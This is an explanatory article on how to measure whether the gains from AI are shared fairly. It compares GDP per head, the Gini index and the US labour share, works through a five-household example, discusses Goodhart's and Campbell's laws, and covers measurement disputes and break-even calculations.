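# Single measures of whether the gains from AI are shared fairly

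## What a single measure of fair sharing has to do

Measures of shared gains are statistics that show how a society divides the benefits of economic growth among its members. Economists have built them for decades, mainly to study poverty and inequality. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives them a new use. If machines take over much of the work that people now do for pay, an economy could grow much richer while many households receive little of the new income or lose part of what they had. AI could also make expertise cheap and so raise the pay of people with little training. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described both possibilities in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) and declined to predict which will occur. Governments and voters will want to know which is happening, and eventually someone will ask for a single number to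 show it.

### Why one number, and why GDP per head cannot be it

A single number is appealing because everyone can see whether it has gone up or down. A long list of indicators does not by itself show whether a country is better off when health improves but incomes fall. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, grants that the narrowness of gross domestic product (GDP) is also its strength, because one figure is easy to communicate and to compare across time and place. Bizikova and Adhikari surveyed reactions to the panel's list of 31 indicators. Some authors feared that policymakers would stay with GDP out of convenience until they had an equally clear alternative, while others thought that any single figure would defeat the purpose. Having to decide in advance which losses can cancel which gains is a real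 drawback of designing a single figure, though a reader with 31 indicators has to make the same decision alone.

GDP is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and GDP per head is that total divided by the population. An extra billion dollars therefore raises GDP per head by the same amount whether it goes to one shareholder or to a million nurses. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recalls a warning from Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounts, that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from its income. The group also calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone.

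GDP may also miss much of what AI produces. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that an enormous economic transformation could barely show up in the statistics and still widen wealth inequality. This problem is separate from the one about distribution, and a better measure of sharing would not by itself fix it.

### The terms

Income is what a household receives over a period, such as a day or a year. Consumption is the goods and services it uses over that period, whether it buys them with income, savings or debt, or gets them free from the state. The two can differ a lot. A retired couple living on savings may consume twice their income, while a very rich household usually consumes a small part of its income.

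Most income comes from work. Capital income is what people get from owning things, in the form of profits, dividends, interest and rent. The labour share is the percentage of output or income that goes to workers. It counts wages, benefits and an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own work. In the United States, the labour share is at a record low, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Transfers are payments a government makes without getting work or goods in return, such as pensions and child benefits. Household disposable income is what a household has to spend after taxes and cash transfers.

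Capital income matters to a measure of fair sharing because so few people have much of it. According to Barr, the bottom half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59 percent. Andrew Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, argues that AI could therefore reduce inequality among workers while increasing it across the population. He cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent among the less experienced and skilled. Someone who looked only at wages might see novices catching up and conclude that the gains were shared fairly, while the larger gain went to the owners of the software.

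The median is the income of the middle household when all households are ranked from poorest to richest. Extra money at the very top raises the mean, or average, but does not change the median.

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 1, where one person has everything. For *n* households with incomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean income *μ*, the formula is:

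G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The top of the fraction adds up the income gaps between all pairs of households, counting each pair twice. Dividing by *n*² gives the average gap, and dividing by twice the mean puts the result on the 0-to-1 scale. Because the formula divides by the mean, doubling every income leaves the index unchanged. In a small population the index cannot reach 1. With five households, its maximum is 0.8.

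### Five households

A made-up economy of five equal-sized households makes the candidate measures easier to compare. Incomes are daily and adjusted for inflation. For simplicity, all output becomes household income, and each household keeps its place in the income ranking. Output doubles from 500 to 1,000, with three possible outcomes.

| Daily income | Before | Owners keep the gains | A dividend shares them | Top earners take them |
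|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest household | 20 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Next poorest | 40 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Middle household (the median) | 70 | 80 | 140 | 40 |
| Next richest | 110 | 170 | 230 | 90 |
| Richest household | 260 | 710 | 470 | 840 |
| Output | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Output per household | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Gini index | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

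The starting point is close to the US income distribution. Barr reports that in 2024 the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52 percent of all income and the bottom fifth 3 percent. Here the richest household has 52 percent and the poorest 4 percent. The gaps between the ten pairs of households add up to 1,100, or 2,200 when each pair counts twice. Dividing 2,200 by 2 × 25 × 100, or 5,000, gives a starting Gini index of 0.44.

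When the owners keep the gains, total pay for work stays at 300 and capital income rises from 200 to 700. The dividend outcome has the same wages and profits, but the government taxes 300 from the richest household's capital income and pays 60 to every household, including the richest. When top earners take the gains, total pay for work doubles to 600, so the labour share is the same as at the start. The richest household gains 580, more than the whole increase in output, because the other four households lose a total of 80.

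Output per household is 200 in all three outcomes. On GDP per head they are the same economy.

### Four meanings of "fair"

People who agree that the gains from AI should be shared fairly may want quite different things. At least four meanings are in use:

- **Floor:** nobody lives below some minimum level of income or consumption.
- **No loss:** nobody is worse off than they would have been without AI.
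- **Part of the gain:** everyone gets some of the extra output.
- **Gaps:** the distance between rich and poor does not widen.

The floor is the easiest to check. If it is set anywhere between 21 and 30 a day, one household is below it at the start, one when owners keep the gains, two when top earners take them, and none with the dividend. *Beyond GDP* (Alkire, Evans and Foster, 2025), a background paper for a United Nations committee, gives the main argument for looking at the bottom in this way, which is that three doctorates for one person do not make up for another person who never went to school. The weakness of the floor is that it ignores everything above it. It would still be met if one household took the entire doubling of output and the others were just over the line.

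No loss is probably what most people have in mind when they worry about their jobs, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. Statisticians can record what people earned in a world with AI, but not what the same people would have earned in the same years without it, so anyone measuring the loss has to assume what those earnings would have been. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) states his assumption openly. He supposes that without AI, output per head would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of it, and he measures workers' later income against that.

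The result can depend on how incomes are assumed to have changed without AI. Suppose that owners keep the gains and that the doubling takes ten years. If incomes would otherwise have stood still, the two poorest of the five households have lost. If every income would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, the middle household would have reached about 85 instead of 80, so three of the five have lost, even though the observed incomes are the same. Tabarrok's comparison also concerns workers in aggregate, which suits his question about how much redistribution AI would require but cannot establish that no individual lost. Anyone who publishes a figure for "people made worse off by AI" should state the assumed income path alongside it.

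Getting part of the gain is a stricter condition than avoiding a loss, because a household whose income stays the same avoids a loss but gains nothing. A survey that follows the same households can measure the gain if it means growth since a particular year, but growth caused by AI again requires a comparison that can't be observed. The phrase "part of the gain" also does not specify how large a part is enough. Under the dividend, the poorest household gets 50 of the extra 500 and the richest gets 210. Some people would call that generous, and others would ask why each household doesn't get 100.

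The meaning about gaps is itself ambiguous, because a gap can be measured as a ratio or as an amount of money. With the dividend, the richest household goes from having 13 times the income of the poorest to less than 7 times, and the Gini index falls, but the difference between their incomes grows from 240 to 400. Most inequality statistics, including the Gini index, measure relative gaps. They can also improve, or hold steady, while everyone gets poorer.

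The example favors the dividend, which passes on every meaning of fair sharing except the gap in money. Real outcomes may be more mixed. If the doubled output gave the five households 40, 60, 90, 140 and 670, each would be better off than before and none would be under the floor, but the Gini index would rise to 0.54. This outcome would be a success by a measure of floors and a failure by a measure of gaps. Both results would be correct, so better data would not resolve the disagreement.

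### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A statistic may describe an economy well for years and then stop doing so once a government adopts it as a goal. The best-known statement of this problem comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart and grew out of monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed the money supply, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks elsewhere were also adopting monetary targets around that time. By his own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the central banks had chosen.

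At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Many people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember, but it leaves out that Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two things. Central banks could still count the money, but they could no longer infer inflation from the count. In the same way, a labour share can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how ordinary households are doing.

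The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar idea in the mid-1970s. Under Campbell's law, the more that decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it tracks. This distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law because it harms the service as well as the statistic. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, police forces were under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which they had perhaps not committed.

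Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the name covers several distinct failures. Three are worth distinguishing for measures of shared gains because they need different remedies.

The simplest way to game a measure is false reporting, which changes the record of an event without changing the event itself, as when police officers put off writing down a complaint until they have solved the crime. Independent records and outside auditors help against this.

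Working only to improve the number is harder to condemn than false reporting, because everyone involved may be working hard and recording honestly. Soviet factories with targets set by weight made the largest nails they could, and factories with targets set by quantity made the smallest. Staff at an employment office whose managers counted placements concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. An audit would find nothing wrong in either case, because the nails and placements were real. The remedy, if there is one, is to choose a number that people can improve only by improving what it is meant to measure. False reporting and working only to improve the number are both forms of gaming, which means improving a reported number without improving what people take it to measure.

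A measure can also stop tracking what it was chosen to track because the economy changes, even if nobody games it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that even a real statistical regularity depends heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. If ordinary pay has always risen with total pay, the labour share will look like a reasonable stand-in for the fortunes of most workers. That relationship no longer holds in the five-household example when top earners take the gains. The labour share stays at 60 percent, but four of the five households become poorer. Rapid automation makes this failure more likely, because within a few years it could change who earns income, where that income comes from and what people buy with it. Audits don't help with this problem, so somebody has to keep checking the measure against other evidence of how people live, and be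 willing to drop it.

### Four questions for every candidate

These failures, together with the four meanings of "fair", lead to four questions that are worth asking of any proposed measure.

- **What does it miss?** This covers the meanings of "fair" that the measure ignores, and also the people and goods outside its data. A measure of wages leaves out a cash dividend. A measure of income leaves out free hospital care.
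- **What moves it without changing lives?** Gaming is one answer, but there are innocent ones too. An owner-manager who takes 1,000 as a dividend instead of a salary lowers the labour share and, taxes aside, has the same money to spend.
- **Who can move it?** The danger is greatest where the people who produce the number also gain or lose by it. Campbell noticed that Chicago's vote counts had elaborate safeguards and a bad reputation, while the census had few safeguards and people trusted it. He thought the public was right, since jobs, money and power hung on the votes and, until shortly before he wrote, very little had hung on the census.
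- **How late does it arrive?** GDP comes out every quarter. For several of the indicators that the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recommends, the average delay is two to four years. In an economy growing by 10 percent a year, a figure that is three years old describes an economy a quarter smaller than the present one.

Alkire and colleagues have a longer list. They propose eight criteria for measures of poverty and well-being:

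1. The measure is clear and easy to understand.
2. It covers several aspects of life.
3. It looks at those aspects together for the same person.
4. It concentrates on shortfalls from a minimum standard, so that abundance at the top cannot hide what happens at the bottom.
5. It allows for the fact that good and bad lives differ from person to person.
6. It responds in a predictable way when one of its components improves.
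7. It can show which groups are falling behind.
8. It does not reward using up the planet's resources.

The eight criteria overlap with the four questions mostly on what a measure misses. Covering several aspects, attending to the same person, setting minimum standards and breaking results down by group all help a measure miss less. The criterion about predictable responses is about whether real improvements show up in the measure, which is close to but different from the question of what moves a number without changing lives. None of the eight criteria covers who can manipulate the measure or how long it takes to appear. That may be reasonable for household surveys of poverty, where change is often slow and the staff who collect the data seldom run the services. The gap is more serious for a number that a government might use to guide policy during rapid automation.

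The eight criteria also favour one kind of measure. Alkire and colleagues conclude that indices built by counting each person's deprivations meet all eight, and that dashboards and conventional composite indices fall short on several. Alkire and Foster invented the counting method that the paper recommends. The paper deliberately sets aside monetary measures and measures of inequality. The labour share or the length of a hospital wait would fail the requirement to cover several aspects of life, because each tracks only one.

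## How the labour share is measured, and why it is at a record low

Workers received 52.7 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labour share is an obvious candidate for a measure of shared gains because it bears directly on the fear that income people used to earn will go to the owners of machines. The figures also come out quickly. The BLS published a revised one about ten weeks after the quarter ended. It is hard to say how much of the fall is real, because a good deal of income is neither plainly pay nor plainly profit, and statisticians have to decide how to classify it.

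### How the BLS computes the series

Giandrea and Sprague (2017) set out the BLS method in *Estimating the US labor share*. It has three steps.

1. Add up what employees earn, including benefits. The figures come mainly from employers' payroll records. Government statisticians assign the pay to the quarter in which people earned it and add an estimate for pay that employers failed to report.
2. Estimate what the self-employed earn from their own work. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her hours and partly a return on the money tied up in the shop, and the records show only the total. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as the average employee in the sector, and multiplies that amount by the hours they work.
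3. Divide the sum by the output of the nonfarm business sector, which is the value of what businesses produce minus what they buy from other businesses and use up.

In symbols, with *W* for employees' total pay, *H*ₑ for their hours, *H*ₛ for the hours of the self-employed and *Y* for output:

Labour share = (W + (W / Hₑ) × Hₛ) / Y

Suppose output is 1,000 and employees earn 480 for 16 hours of work, or 30 an hour. If the self-employed work 2 hours, the BLS counts 60 as their labour income, whatever they actually earned, and the labour share is 540 out of 1,000, or 54 percent.

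The nonfarm business sector covers about three quarters of the economy. The BLS leaves out farms because their output is volatile. It leaves out government and nonprofit organisations because statisticians measure their output largely by what they pay their staff, so their labour share would automatically be close to 100 percent.

### The path to 52.7 percent

For most of the postwar period the labour share was so steady that economists took its stability for granted. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak at 66.2 percent, in the last quarter of 1960. The share was still between 62 and 64 percent around the recession of 2001. It fell below 60 percent for the first time in 2005, dropped sharply during the financial crisis and levelled off in the 2010s. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) estimates that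 it then fell 1.6 percentage points between the pandemic and the middle of 2026. S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4 percent for the 1980s, 61.7 percent for the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020.

The labour share has hit several record lows in a row over the last year. Fortune (2026) reported a new low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. The share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 52.7 percent in the third.

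The labour share can fall while pay rises. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 4.2 percent, or 0.7 percent after inflation. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent, so the labour cost of a unit of output rose 1.8 percent. The labour share fell because businesses raised their prices by more than that. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the same year.

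Small movements in the series, such as the difference of a tenth of a point between the last two quarters, mean little because the data are revised. Within weeks, the BLS revised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent. Estimates for older quarters change too. In 2017 Giandrea and Sprague reported a labour share of 58.4 percent for the third quarter of 2016, but in the series as Phillips charted it in August 2026, the years since 2010 lie mostly between 54 and 57 percent. The drop of roughly ten points since 2000 is far too large for revisions to explain, and the argument about it concerns definitions.

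### The self-employed

In 2002, Douglas Gollin made the classic case for including the self-employed in the labour share. In many poor countries most people work for themselves, so a labour share that counts only employees' wages makes it look as if workers there receive almost nothing. When Gollin included pay for the self-employed, the labour share in most countries was between 65 and 80 percent.

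In the United States, the dispute is about the trend. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that about a third of the apparent fall in the labour share came from how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) imputes pay to the self-employed. The problem is clearest in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, when the BLS method credited the self-employed with more pay for their work than their entire income, which would mean that their shops and tools lost money. Overstating the share in the 1980s makes the later fall look steeper. After correcting for this, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin still found a drop of slightly more than 4 percentage points between the 1948–87 average and the 2010–12 average, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*.

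The labour share still falls when the self-employed are matched more closely to similar employees. Giandrea and Jay Stewart assigned the self-employed the average wage of corporate employees in the same occupation, instead of the sector's average wage. This raised the labour share by an average of 0.27 percentage points between 1979 and 2013. The correction was about half a point in the early years and had nearly vanished by the end, so it makes the fall slightly larger. An OECD paper, *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, matched people by sex, age, industry and education and got a share 2.5 points higher, but that result concerns the level of the share, not its fall.

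The imputation may still be affecting the trend. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (DiSalvo and York, 2026) estimates that the BLS method treated less than a fifth of self-employment income as a return on capital in 1990 and treats about half of it that way today. Self-employment income is around 9 percent of the sector's output, so this change alone would lower the labour share by close to 3 percentage points. The self-employed may rely more on capital than they did in 1990, but it seems at least as likely that many of them now earn much more per hour than the average employee, and that the method counts the excess as profit.

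### Owners who pay themselves in profit

Owner-managers of incorporated firms can often choose whether to call their income wages or profit, and they tend to choose whichever is taxed less. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) is the most convincing of the measurement papers because it provides direct evidence of firms relabelling owners' income.

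An American C corporation pays corporate income tax, and its shareholders pay tax again on dividends. An S corporation pays no corporate tax, and its owners report its profits on their personal tax returns. In 2017, taking income as wages rather than profit saved a high-earning owner-manager of a C corporation about 7 cents on the dollar, while in an S corporation taking it as profit saved nearly 4 cents. After a 1986 tax reform made the S form more attractive, a growing part of American business adopted it.

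Smith and colleagues followed 183,000 firms that switched from C-corporation to S-corporation status between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, reported pay fell by 2.29 percent of sales and reported profit rose to match. The effect was largest in small firms and absent only in the very biggest. Allowing for firm size, the pay relabelled as profit came to 1.22 percent of all S-corporation sales. Adding it back raises the corporate sector's labour share in 2017 by 0.89 points. Many law firms, consultancies and hedge funds had organised as partnerships, which the national accounts place outside the corporate sector. Including these labour-heavy businesses adds another 0.79 points. The corporate labour share fell from 62.9 to 57.9 percent between 1978 and 2017, and the two corrections remove 32 percent of that fall. The rest of the fall all happened after the early 2000s.

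This result covers the corporate sector and does not apply directly to the BLS headline series. In that series, a partner in a law firm counts as self-employed, so the BLS values her work at the average employee's hourly pay and treats the rest of her earnings as capital income. The bias is in the same direction but may differ in size.

### Depreciation and taxes

The BLS divides by gross output, which includes what businesses must spend to replace worn-out buildings, machines and software. Nobody receives that money as income. Giandrea and Sprague think gross output is the better denominator for asking whether pay keeps up with productivity, and output net of depreciation is better for asking how much of what is available to consume goes to workers. Measuring whether gains are shared fairly is closer to the second purpose.

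The choice matters a great deal. DiSalvo and York, who work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, calculate that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of US gross domestic income went to depreciation in the second quarter of 2026. Taxes on production and imports took 7.0 cents and corporate income tax 2.8 cents. Using their figures, the labour share for that one quarter could be any of the following:

| Definition | Labour share |
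|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 50.4% |
| BLS series (nonfarm business, with imputed pay for the self-employed) | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay as a share of income after depreciation and these taxes | 68.3% |
| The same, with all self-employment income counted as labour | 77.4% |

DiSalvo and York rightly reject the implication, in some commentary on the BLS series, that capital receives almost half of the country's income. They also argue that the labour share is not at a record low but has returned to an earlier level. Employees received roughly 69 percent of net income in the late 1940s, 75 percent in the 1970s and 68.3 percent today. This argument is weaker because it leaves out the self-employed, who received about 18 percent of net income in the late 1940s, when far more Americans farmed, and receive about 9 percent today. If all of that income counts as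 labour income, the labour share has fallen from 87 percent to 77 percent. DiSalvo and York also subtract corporate income tax from profits but not income tax from wages. Adding the corporate tax back lowers their 68.3 percent to about 66 percent. By their figures, the part of net income that goes unambiguously to capital has risen from 13 percent in the late 1940s to 22.6 percent today, and more than half of the rise has come since 2000.

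Tariffs have recently made the treatment of taxes more important. Customs duties count as part of the value of output but not as pay, so every extra dollar of tariff revenue lowers the BLS labour share, although no owner of capital receives it. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, removed taxes on production and imports from the denominator. His version still falls from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but it does not fall between 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

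### Software and research as investment

In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) studied 90 years of US data and found that a change in the accounting treatment of software, research and other intellectual property explains the whole decline in the labour share.

A firm might sell goods worth 100 and pay 60 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old rules the software was a running cost, so output was 100 and the labour share was 60 percent. Since 1999 the US national accounts have gradually moved to treating such spending as investment. The firm's output is now 110, made up of goods worth 100 and software worth 10. Wages are still 60, so the labour share is 54.5 percent. The additional 10 counts as income for the owners. As firms spend more on software and research, the gap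 between the two methods widens, and the labour share gradually falls even if nobody's pay has changed.

The new rules make sense in counting software as investment, since it lasts for years, as machines do. But they are applied inconsistently, because the accounts count software and research as investment while still treating most advertising, staff training and reorganisation as running costs. Atkeson (2020), in *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share*, addresses this problem by working through different hypotheses about how to measure firms' investment in intangible capital. On Koh and colleagues' findings, the long decline would disappear if all of these were treated as costs. Treating them all as investment would lower the labour share in every year and change the trend by an amount that depends on how fast the uncounted kinds have grown. The case for consistent accounting is strong,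 but it would not necessarily show that the labour share has held steady.

There are several replies. Software loses value quickly, so subtracting depreciation from output should remove much of what the new rules added, yet employees' pay has still fallen by almost 7 points as a share of net income since the 1970s. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon corrected for self-employment, housing income and the choice of start and end dates and found no general decline across advanced economies, but the US after 2000 remains "a puzzle", according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). Atkeson himself still uses the decline in Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, where the fall in labour's share of corporate output partly explains high share prices. The labour share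 also dropped after the pandemic, which a paper from 2020 cannot account for.

The corrections can't be added together, because they overlap and use different data series and periods. One removes a third of the fall in the labour share, another removes a different third, and another removes all of it. A reasonable judgement, though not a calculation, is that bookkeeping explains a large part of the decline up to about 2017, perhaps half, and that a real decline since 2000 remains.

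### Pay in shares

Ideally the accounts would record stock-based pay when employees earn it, but the data do not allow this for stock options, and equity pay generally enters the accounts when it becomes taxable. If an engineer receives shares worth $100,000 in 2024 and they are worth $300,000 when she takes ownership in 2026, all $300,000 counts as compensation in 2026. A stock market boom can therefore raise the labour share through the gains of a fairly small group of employees. AI companies' share prices are high, so the labour share might be a little lower without these gains, though it is hard to say by how much.

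### Too many explanations

Economists have proposed many causes for whatever part of the fall is real. Grossman and Oberfield (2021) reviewed the literature in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and concluded that the papers together explain the decline "many times over".

Automation, the explanation closest to the worries about AI, lowers the labour share only if machines are good enough substitutes for workers. Suppose machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using 10 percent more machinery per worker, the division of income stays about the same. If they use 20 percent more, capital's share rises. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman examined more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline in the labour share to cheaper investment goods, above all computers. Robert Lawrence thinks instead that machines and workers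 mostly complement each other. In his view, technology has enabled each worker to do the work of more people, and the labour share has fallen because this made labour in effect more plentiful relative to capital.

Other explanations concern market power. Very large, very profitable firms spend a small part of their revenue on wages, so an industry's labour share falls as they take business from their competitors. Globalisation could have a similar effect if American companies move the most labour-intensive stages of production abroad, which Elsby and his co-authors considered an important cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames deliberate policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining power against employers, and regards technology as largely a distraction. Lincicome (2026), in *Capitalists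 of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers*, also blames government policy, but not corporations.

The labour share has fallen mainly within industries, rather than because the economy shifted towards industries that employ few people. The New York Fed economists split the changes in payroll's share of output around the last three recessions into changes within industries and movement between them, and found that the movement contributed little or nothing. Giandrea and Sprague found that changes within industries mattered about four times as much as movement between them from 1997 to 2014. In nondurable manufacturing, for instance, employees' share of output fell from 49 to 34 percent. This does little to separate the main suspected causes, since robots, dominant firms, offshoring and weak unions can all lower the labour share within a single industry.

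Grossman and Oberfield attribute much of the overcounting to cross-sectional data. A typical study compares industries or regions that were more exposed to robots, for example, with others that were less exposed. It can show that the labour share fell further in the more exposed group. But workers and customers move between the groups, which changes the less exposed group too, so the difference between them may not equal the effect on the whole economy.

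What happens to wages when the labour share falls depends on the cause. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that in a competitive economy automation can lower the labour share while raising the average wage, if output grows enough to offset labour's smaller share. If market power caused the fall, they would expect wages to fall too.

### Whether AI has contributed yet

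The evidence that AI has lowered the labour share is thin so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist of EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He credits about a decade of ordinary automation, along with capital spending and slower hiring by companies that had taken on too many people. He thinks AI has so far added to concentration. He does not find this reassuring, because he sees no reason for the labour share to stop falling at 50 percent.

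The timing supports him. DiSalvo and York find that the largest jump in capital's share of net income came in 2020 and 2021, before the public had access to modern AI tools. The New York Fed economists found that the labour share's path since the pandemic resembles its path after recessions before 2000, when it fell during the recovery and rose again only late in the expansion. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its average of 2.3 percent since the end of 2019. If AI were already widening the gap between output and pay across the economy, one would expect productivity growth to have picked up somewhat.

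Prakken's result is more telling because he expected the opposite. He regards a falling labour share as the surest sign that AI agents are replacing workers, but he found no fall after removing indirect taxes. His data stop at the first quarter of 2026, though, and the BLS series has dropped by about a point since then. Effects in a few exposed occupations could also be too small to show in a figure that covers three quarters of the economy. Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay. They may be right, but the labour share is not yet good evidence for it.

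### Moving the number without helping workers

One percentage point of nonfarm business output is roughly $240 billion a year. No single company can change the labour share much, but tax law can because it changes the behaviour of millions of firms at once. If Congress taxed S corporation owners' wages less than their profits, many owners would go back to reporting their income as wages. Smith and colleagues' 2017 estimate implies that a complete reversal would raise the corporate labour share by about 0.9 points without raising any employee's pay. The law requires owners who work in their firms to pay themselves a "reasonable" wage, but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* describes this as a loose idea, and the tax authorities rarely enforce it.

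A government could get a similar result by changing which taxes it collects. Suppose it cut sales taxes by 1 percent of output and raised employers' social security contributions by the same amount, while shop prices and take-home pay stayed the same. The labour share would rise by one percentage point, because employers' contributions count as compensation.

A chief executive's salary and bonus count as labour income, just like a cleaner's wages. If companies turned $240 billion of profit into bonuses for senior managers, the labour share would also rise by a percentage point. In the extreme case, top earners take the gains, which is why Jared Bernstein, in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, recommends looking at median pay as well.

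The BLS measure of the labour share can rise when employers turn low-paid staff into contractors. Suppose a sector produces $8,000 of output, and its employees work 90 hours at $50 and 10 hours at $20. Total pay is $4,700, and the labour share is 58.75 percent. The employers then dismiss the low-paid workers and take them back as self-employed contractors at $15 an hour. The BLS values the contractors' hours at the average employee's hourly pay, which is now $50. Measured labour income therefore rises to $5,000 and the labour share to 62.5 percent, although the contractors' hourly pay has fallen by a quarter and nobody else's has changed. In a country whose statisticians count only employees' wages, the same dismissals would lower the labour share to 56.25 percent.

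## What a falling labour share means when output grows fast

Workers' total income is the labour share multiplied by output. If output grows fast enough, the labour share can fall a long way before workers as a group have less than they would have had otherwise. In September 2026 Alex Tabarrok calculated how far it can fall, and his result is probably the best argument against using the labour share to measure whether gains are shared.

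### The break-even share

Suppose that output is *Y* today and the labour share is *s*₀. Output would grow at a yearly rate *g* without AI and grows at a rate *a* with it. After *T* years without AI, workers would receive *s*₀ × *Y* × (1 + *g*)ᵀ. With AI and a new labour share *s*, they receive *s* × *Y* × (1 + *a*)ᵀ. The two amounts are equal when the labour share is

s* = s₀ × ((1 + g) / (1 + a))ᵀ

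If the actual labour share is above this break-even share, workers in total are better off with AI even if the government does nothing. If it is below, the difference is the transfer, as a percentage of GDP, that would make up their loss.

Tabarrok assumes a 60 percent labour share and 2 percent growth without AI. The break-even share after ten years is then about 45 percent if AI raises growth to 5 percent, and 28 percent if AI raises it to 10 percent. He then compares three views of what AI will do. The first follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI can profitably replace much labour. The second is Tabarrok's own, and the third follows Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

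| View of AI | Growth per head | Labour share after ten years | Break-even share | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces few tasks and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59.4% | 2.7% of GDP |
| It also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 48.9% | None |
| It displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% of GDP |

The break-even column applies the formula to his growth rates, and rounding explains the difference of a tenth in the first row. Judged by the labour share alone, the first outcome is better than the second, although workers lose in the first and gain in the second. The third requires a transfer only about twice as large as the first does, even though it looks catastrophic.

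### The United States since 2000

Total US labour income has risen since 2000, even though the labour share fell from 63.9 percent to 52.7 percent. Output had to grow by more than 21 percent to offset that fall, and real GDP has grown by roughly 70 percent. That implies an increase in labour income of about 40 percent, or around 17 percent per worker, since employment has grown by about a fifth. These figures are rough because GDP covers more than the nonfarm businesses in the labour share series. Workers' purchasing power has also grown by less than they suggest, because consumer prices have risen faster than the prices of what businesses produce. But labour income has clearly risen, which agrees with Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026). It charts real labour compensation at a record high and finds a similar, noisier pattern per member of the labour force.

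A 17 percent increase in pay over 26 years is only about 0.6 percent a year. Output per worker rose by about 42 percent, and pay would have kept up if the labour share had stayed the same. Marginal Revolution dismisses this comparison, arguing that more productive capital may have caused both the extra output and the lower share. If so, workers could not have had the growth without the fall. If employers' market power caused the fall, workers probably could have had the growth anyway, and the fall cost them a good deal of pay. The break-even calculation can't distinguish between these cases because it takes growth as given.

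### Losers within an unchanged total

In the five-household example, the break-even share is 30 percent if output would otherwise have stayed the same. The labour share is also 30 percent when owners keep the gains, so by this test nobody needs compensation, even though the poorest household has lost half its income and the next poorest a quarter. The labour share is still 30 percent when a dividend makes every household better off, and it is 60 percent when top earners take the gains and four of the five households lose.

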